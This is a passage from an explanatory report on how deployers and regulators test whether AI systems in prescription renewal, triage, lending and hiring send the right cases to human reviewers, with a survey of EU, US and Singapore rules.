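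A second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information. Doctronic's data show that at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases, a more favourable figure that would put recall at about 90%. But this second review could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecked the 91% of cases that the first physician had approved, some of which may have been mistakes.

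The physicians worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The state has since begun an independent review.

### When the reviewer has the same gaps as the system

The physicians in Utah judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. This tests the AI's judgement, but it can't reveal facts the AI failed to collect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a pharmacy dispensing record shows which drugs a patient has received, while a full health record might also show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. If the patient doesn't mention these, the AI and the physician can agree on a wrong answer.

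The memorandum recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or have a free video appointment, without requiring either. It argues that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions with no more information than Doctronic has when patients do neither. That comparison is fair for deciding whether to allow the pilot, but the memorandum concedes that missing information matters most for patients with chronic illnesses, whom the pilot serves. The state could find out how often the missing information changes the decision by asking a random sample of patients for their full records and having a physician decide from those.

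Full review protects patients in the meantime, but only as long as the physicians keep reading carefully. When the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

### Deciding when to reduce review

The Doctronic agreement lists what the company must measure before each reduction in review, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds. A later agreement with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medication, sets them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most 4 disagreements in the first stage and 9 in the second.

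The larger second stage screens out systems that pass the first by luck. If physicians would disagree with 2% of a system's decisions in the long run, the system would have about a 44% chance of passing the first stage but less than a 1% chance of passing the second. A deployer that stopped full review after 250 cases with good results would often miss this rate of disagreement.

Doctronic would have failed Legion's first test with either 91% or 97%, although it handles a much wider range of drugs. In most of the disputed cases, the second physician disagreed with the first one's request for more information. If two physicians can't agree on 98% of cases, even an excellent system may fall short of that pass mark, unless the reviewers accept whatever it recommends. Before choosing a pass mark, a deployer should therefore measure how often reviewers agree with each other when they can't see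 the system's answer.

Utah's pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires them to check every decision for 1,000 patients. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* also describes this full review. If 10 of 1,000 decisions were wrong, physicians checking every decision could find all 10, while those checking a random 10% would find none about 35% of the time.

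### "No serious adverse events"

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. A physician had to authorize every renewal during that time, so this is evidence about the AI and the physicians together, and the AI might do worse alone.

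Tools that patients use without such a check have a similar record, and it is also weaker evidence than it sounds. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) searched for prospective studies of AI triage with real patients and found four, all of tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees. It found none of a system based on machine learning or generative AI, though England announced a national rollout of AI triage through its health service's app in 2026.

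| Country | What the researchers compared the tool's advice with | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | A nurse's triage | 17.2% (151 of 877) | 29% (255 of 877) |
| Canada | A physician's triage, counting only missed urgent cases that could cause harm as under-triage | 2% (9 of 581) | 27% (76 of 281, emergency patients only) |
| Netherlands | A nurse's telephone triage | 11% (14 of 126) | 8% (10 of 126) |
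| United States | Whether the patient went to an emergency department within 48 hours | 12.5% (2 of 16) | Not reported |

We mostly can't tell from the range of 2% to 17.2% which tool is safer, because the studies counted different things. The Finnish researchers also counted how often the tool recommended non-urgent care or self-care for a patient whom the nurse considered urgent. By that narrower definition, the tool was unsafe for 21 of the 877 patients, or 2.4%, which is close to the Canadian result. Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of the studies and got an average safe-triage rate of 91%, with a confidence interval from 32% to 99.5%, which they rightly treat as exploratory.

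The American study has a different problem. It counted the tool's advice to stay at home as correct if the patient didn't go to an emergency department, so it missed cases where the advice was wrong and the patient followed it.

The review's table lists adverse events as "Not assessed" for all four studies, and none of them followed patients over time. No study reported a serious adverse event caused by the triage advice, but the researchers would probably not have known if a patient had stayed at home on a tool's advice and collapsed three days later.

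The Finnish researchers examined their 21 unsafe assessments and found that no patient's safety had been compromised. But a nurse had also assessed each of those patients, so the tool's advice presumably didn't decide their care. Even if researchers had followed all 1,303 patients in the pooled studies and found no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still have been as high as 1 in 430, or about 230 patients a year in a service that sees 100,000.

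A deployer has to follow up on cases to find evidence of harm. For example, a clinic could phone a random sample of patients a week after the software advised them, or check whether they later went to hospital. It should do this after the software starts acting without human review, because before then a reviewer may have prevented the harm.

### When the escalation rate falls

After launch, the escalation rate is the easiest figure to monitor because the software records it automatically, but it is easy to misread. Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications a month and its escalation rate drops from 12.6% to 9%.

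| | At launch | Later, if the trigger improved | Later, if the trigger got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applications escalated** | 1,255 | 900 | 900 |
| **Relevant applications escalated** | 285 | 285 | 205 |
| **Relevant applications missed** | 15 | 15 | 95 |
| **Error rate among automated cases** | 0.17% | 0.16% | 1.04% |

In the middle column, brokers might have started sending clearer documents, so the underwriters received 355 fewer routine files. In the last column, the vendor might have changed the model so that it now decides with high confidence applications it used to escalate. In either case, the underwriters would notice only that they had less work.

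The same ambiguity could arise in Utah. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many escalations overly cautious. If tuning removed every needless escalation and no others, the escalation rate would fall from 28% to about 19%. But tuning is rarely that precise, and a physician would probably have questioned some of the newly approved renewals. The company should therefore check the renewals that the new settings approve but the old settings would have escalated.

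### Why the sample has to be random

Only a check of automated cases can distinguish the last two columns of the lender's table, because that is where the misses are.

Complaints are a poor substitute for checking cases, because an applicant whom the software wrongly refuses may complain, but one who gets a loan they can't afford has no reason to at first. Checking only the cases with the lowest confidence would overlook mistakes made with high confidence, such as the psychiatric emergencies that chatbots missed. Doctronic's agreement also provides for a language model to review all patient interactions. The model could flag some problems quickly, but the NatWest results suggest that people should still check a random sample of the cases it doesn't flag.

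The number of cases in the sample matters more than the percentage sampled. If a service handles 300 renewals a month, a 5% sample is 15 cases. Even if 2% of renewals are wrong, the reviewers will find no errors in about three months out of four. The service could review more cases while volume is low, or combine several months before drawing conclusions.

A random sample also contains few people from small groups. If one applicant in 20 is self-employed, a sample of 500 will include only about 25. The lender can draw extra self-employed applicants at random and reweight the results. Alamoudi and colleagues found that none of the four triage studies compared accuracy between groups of patients, though some recorded age, sex or ethnicity.

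### A stop rule

A deployer should decide before launch what result would make it stop. The lender could adopt the following rule:

- Each month, draw 500 automated decisions at random and have underwriters decide them again without seeing the software's answer.
- If four or more were wrong, require an underwriter's approval for every decision until the lender has found the cause and the repaired system has passed a new test.
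- Do the same immediately if a missed escalation seriously harms even one applicant.

At the error rate in the middle column, the lender would expect about one error in 500, and the chance of finding four or more is about 1%. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 11%. At the error rate in the last column, the lender would expect about five errors, and the rule would stop the software in the first month about 76% of the time and within two months about 94% of the time.

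A limit of three errors would raise the chance of catching the problem in the first month to about 89%, but it would also raise the monthly risk of a false alarm to about 5%. The lender would have nearly an even chance of stopping a sound system at least once a year. These calculations assume that the underwriters' second decisions are right, so another underwriter should confirm each apparent error.

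The rule adds 500 checks to the 900 escalated applications, so the lender should subtract the time those checks take from the time it expects the software to save. A stop would also send another 9,100 applications a month to underwriters who normally see 900. Unless the lender has a fallback, such as returning to the last version that passed or accepting fewer applications, its managers will be under strong pressure to ignore the rule.

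### Changes that call for a retest

A new model version needs a retest even if the vendor describes it as an improvement. The lender can run the new version silently beside the old one on the same live applications. Both versions might escalate 12.6% of the applications yet disagree on whether to escalate 800 of them. Underwriters can learn most about the difference by reviewing those 800, but they also need to review a random sample of the rest to find mistakes both versions make.

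New instructions need the same treatment, since even one added sentence changed GPT-5-mini's choices in the loan experiment.

Utah's pilot shows how quickly a tested system can change. In May 2026, the memorandum proposed taking flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs off the list of drugs the AI could renew. It also proposed that the AI ask patients on certain blood thinners about bleeding, recent surgery and other risks, and escalate the request if they answered yes to any question. After those changes, the figures from the first five months would no longer describe the system. A tester can easily check that a "yes" leads to a physician, but checking that the AI recognizes "my gums bleed when I brush my teeth" as a yes takes more work.

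The mix of patients or applicants can change without anyone intending it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges an unknown self-selection bias among the pilot's users. If the first patients mostly take one familiar drug and later ones take six, good results from the first group won't reliably predict results for the second. A deployer should track features of incoming cases, such as the number of medicines per patient or the share of self-employed applicants, and retest the system when those features move outside the tested range.

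A vendor may also change its product without telling anyone. To detect this, the lender can rerun a fixed set of several hundred old applications every week and compare the routing with the previous week's. If the routing normally changes for 2% of them and one week it changes for 9%, the lender should ask the vendor what happened. The lender should keep the set secret, because a vendor that knows which applications are in it could make sure their routing never changes.

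## What the law requires to be tested

In October 2026, a lender in Europe or the United States could skip most of the tests described so far without breaking the law. Legislators usually require a person to be available, which is easier to write into a rule than a requirement to prove that the right cases reach that person. Under the FHA's mortgage rules, which are typical, an underwriter must review every loan the scorecard refers, but the lender doesn't have to show that the scorecard refers the right ones.

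Several laws give people a right to ask for human review. This differs from escalation, in which the system itself hands a case to a human. An applicant whose loan the software refuses can ask for review if they suspect a mistake, but a patient whom software wrongly tells to stay at home has no reason to ask for a nurse and depends on the system to escalate the case.

### What counts as high-risk in the EU

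The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, many of which are listed in Annex III. Point 4 includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Point 5 includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and software that assesses people's creditworthiness, unless it is used to detect fraud.

The credit entry covers only natural persons, so it excludes software that assesses loans to limited companies. The triage entry clearly covers a tool that prioritizes patients in an emergency department, but it may not cover a chatbot that advises people at home. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. A vendor can claim an exemption for software that does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless the software profiles people, as most tools that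 score applicants do.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, as the National Law Review reports, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices. Triage software can belong to both groups, so its vendor would be wise to plan for the earlier date. Systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

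The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, cite late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Those standards are meant to give vendors practical ways to meet the Act's requirements, so for now vendors have a duty to test but no agreed method for doing so.

### What Articles 9 and 14 demand

Article 9 requires a vendor to test a high-risk system before selling it, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The Act doesn't name the metrics, so a vendor could choose overall accuracy and set the threshold at 95%. The software in the earlier loan example would then pass even if it never escalated a case.

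Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. These requirements cover what a person can do with a case they are looking at, but not cases the system never shows them.

Together, Articles 9 and 14 may require more. The tests under Article 9 must also show that the system meets the Act's other technical requirements, including effective oversight. If a vendor says in its instructions that difficult cases go to a person, oversight can't be effective unless the trigger finds those cases. A regulator could therefore ask for the trigger's recall, the share of difficult cases it catches. This is a reasonable reading of the Act, but no court has confirmed it, and a vendor could reply that Article 14 requires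 only the means of oversight.

Vendors of the hiring, credit and triage software listed in Annex III can generally certify their own compliance without an outside body. According to the Omnibus recitals, if the software is also a medical device, the vendor should follow the assessment procedure for medical devices, which may involve an outside body.

### What European deployers must do

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also suspend the system if they have reason to think using it as instructed creates a serious risk. None of these duties requires them to test, before launch, the trigger that sends cases to a human. A deployer that monitors only the escalated cases could miss every error in the cases the system decided alone.

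Article 27 also requires certain deployers to assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and lenders that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness. Most private employers are exempt. The assessment must describe who could be harmed, how human oversight will work and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. A lender could meet the oversight requirement by writing that an underwriter reviews every referred application, without knowing how many applications the software fails to refer.

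The Omnibus made it easier for deployers to test whether a system escalates one ethnic group's cases more often than another's. This test requires data on people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects strictly. The Act originally allowed vendors of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, and the Omnibus extended this permission to deployers. It also weakened a duty on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they must support its development.

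### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. In those cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

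In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign off on each decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

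How often staff depart from a score is relevant under the judgment, but the judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. Like any override rate, that figure is a poor guide to whether staff review cases well, because a bank could appear less reliant on scores by overriding them at random.

### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

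The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each share by the highest one to get an impact ratio. If a tool advances 200 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.18 / 0.20, or 0.9. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

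The audit doesn't measure whether the tool selects the right people. A tool that advanced one applicant in five by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1. The law sets no minimum impact ratio. The audit also leaves out age and disability, and it doesn't require a separate count of applications sent to a recruiter, so it can miss cases where one group's applications are sent more often than another's.

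An employer may not need an audit if its recruiters have enough discretion. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If recruiters treat the score as one of several equally weighted factors, the law doesn't apply, even if the score sways them in practice.

### Colorado and California

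Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, is due to start on 1 January 2027, though a legal challenge by xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people.

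Colorado's new law removes some duties that might have led to testing. It no longer requires impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) or imposes a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The law now mostly covers notice, record-keeping and rights for the person affected. Those rights include explanations, correction of data and "meaningful human review", according to a news aggregator's summary (Particle.news, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*). People can use these rights after a decision, but the rights don't show a deployer which decisions should have gone to a human.

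California's privacy regulations on automated decisions cover lending, hiring and healthcare, and businesses already using such tools must comply by 1 January 2027. The regulations apply only where a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the tool's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employer that wants to stay outside the rules must therefore be able to show that its recruiters meet these conditions. Many loan applications and medical records are exempt because other privacy laws cover them.

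Where the regulations apply, a business must assess the privacy risks and usually let people opt out of the automated decision. It can skip the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An employer can also skip the opt-out for a tool that only assesses whether applicants can do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The regulations don't specify how to show that a tool works.

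California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, don't require employers to test hiring software for bias, but courts can consider whether an employer did so when an applicant claims discrimination. They can also consider how recent and thorough the test was, what it found, and how the employer responded. This gives employers a reason to test properly for discrimination, but they gain no similar protection from testing whether the software passes unclear applications to a person.

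### Banks in the United States and Singapore

Since 2011, American banks had followed federal guidance on checking their models. On 17 April 2026, three regulators jointly replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance is expected to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

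The new guidance is not binding. One of the regulators said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism" (quoted in RegReport, *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). Regulators can still criticise a bank whose poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law (KPMG, 2026).

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore covers a conventional credit score with a fixed cut-off for referrals, but not a language model that chooses which loans to escalate. Language models seem to need the guidance more, given how erratic some were in the loan experiment. The regulators plan to ask for information on such models, so the exclusion may not last.

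On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines that cover all forms of AI at all financial institutions. Institutions should list their AI systems, assess the risk of each and apply controls in proportion to that risk, including testing, human oversight and monitoring. Using AI for credit decisions calls for stricter controls than using it to draft emails, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). The expectations on governance and risk assessment start in October 2027, and those on testing and human control start a year later.

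The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) lets institutions choose their tests but holds them responsible for the results, even if a vendor built the software. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that an institution should consider restricting, suspending or replacing a vendor's product if it can't bring the product's risk within acceptable limits. A bank that relied on the vendor's figures would struggle to show that it had met this expectation.

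Under the November 2025 draft, oversight would also have had to account for reviewers' automation bias and decision fatigue and include documented interventions, according to Mondaq. A bank following the draft would have needed to consider whether its underwriters were too tired to notice a mistake, which few of the other rules address. In March 2026, MAS published a handbook with practical help and case studies for institutions. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms helped write it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

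### Medical software and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device, but Congress has exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves instead of relying primarily on it. The vendor doesn't have to show that clinicians actually do so. FDA guidance, revised in January 2026, treats software for urgent decisions more strictly because a clinician may have no time for that review.

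The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. But under a separate policy, the FDA generally doesn't enforce its device requirements on software that asks about symptoms and recommends a type of healthcare facility. A simple symptom checker can therefore recommend a clinic or an emergency department without the FDA having seen its under-triage rate. The policy was written before chatbots such as ChatGPT Health, and it isn't clear how far it covers them.

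The FDA is much stricter about software that flags urgent scans, such as a brain scan that may show a stroke, so that a specialist looks at them sooner. The manufacturer must describe its test protocol and data in advance and show that the software triages scans effectively. The test set must contain enough cases from important patient groups to calculate confidence intervals for each group. The FDA reviews the results before the product goes on sale.

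This is the clearest legal requirement here for evidence that a trigger works. But it covers an unusually safe kind of trigger, because a specialist still reads the scans that the software doesn't flag. If the software misses a stroke, the scan waits longer in the queue, whereas a loan application that lending software fails to escalate may never reach a person.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Setting covered | Test required | Who tests | Must the trigger's reliability be shown? |
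|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Personal credit, hiring, emergency triage | Performance against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Vendor | Not explicitly, but a regulator could argue for it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions made solely by automation | None specified | Nobody | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race or ethnicity | Independent auditor | No |
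| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Consequential decisions | No impact assessment | Nobody specified | Not among the main duties |
| California privacy regulations | Lending, hiring and healthcare decisions without human involvement | Privacy risk assessment | Deployer | No |
| California employment regulations | Hiring and other employment decisions | None, but bias tests can count as evidence | Employer, if it chooses | No |
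| US bank guidance | Bank models, except generative and agentic AI | Checks in proportion to risk, not binding | Bank | No |
| FDA rule on scan triage | Software that flags urgent scans | Performance tests with a protocol set in advance | Manufacturer, with FDA review | Yes |
| MAS guidelines, from October 2027 | All AI at financial institutions | Testing in proportion to risk | Institution | Left to the institution |

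### How much the law should prescribe

The best reason to prescribe tests is that the deployer doesn't bear all the harm when its software fails to hand a case to a human. A lender saves the cost of a review each time its software decides alone, while an applicant it wrongly refuses goes without the loan. The lender may never learn of the mistake, so losses and customer complaints won't push it to fix the rule that decides which cases go to a human. If it can also choose the metric, it can choose one that hides the problem, such as overall accuracy. A common test would prevent this and let buyers compare products.

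The best reason to let deployers choose the method is that the right test depends on local facts. The pass mark depends on how serious a mistake would be, how accurate the reviewers are and how many cases they can handle. The revised sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different health systems, so a single threshold set in law would have been wrong for some of them. A prescribed test can also become the only test anyone runs. An employer in New York, for example, can pay for an audit every year and never learn whether its tool rejects good applicants.

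The second argument is a strong objection to a fixed threshold but a weak one to a fixed procedure. A law could require every deployer to have people recheck a random sample of the decisions its software made alone, and to report the sample size, the number of missed escalations and how it defines a miss. The deployer would still choose and defend its own threshold. The FDA's rule on scans already works roughly this way, since it requires confidence intervals and a protocol set in advance but no particular accuracy. Small deployers would struggle most, because a clinic with few emergencies can't collect enough cases to estimate its miss rate reliably. They could pool their results, or the law could require the vendor to pool them.
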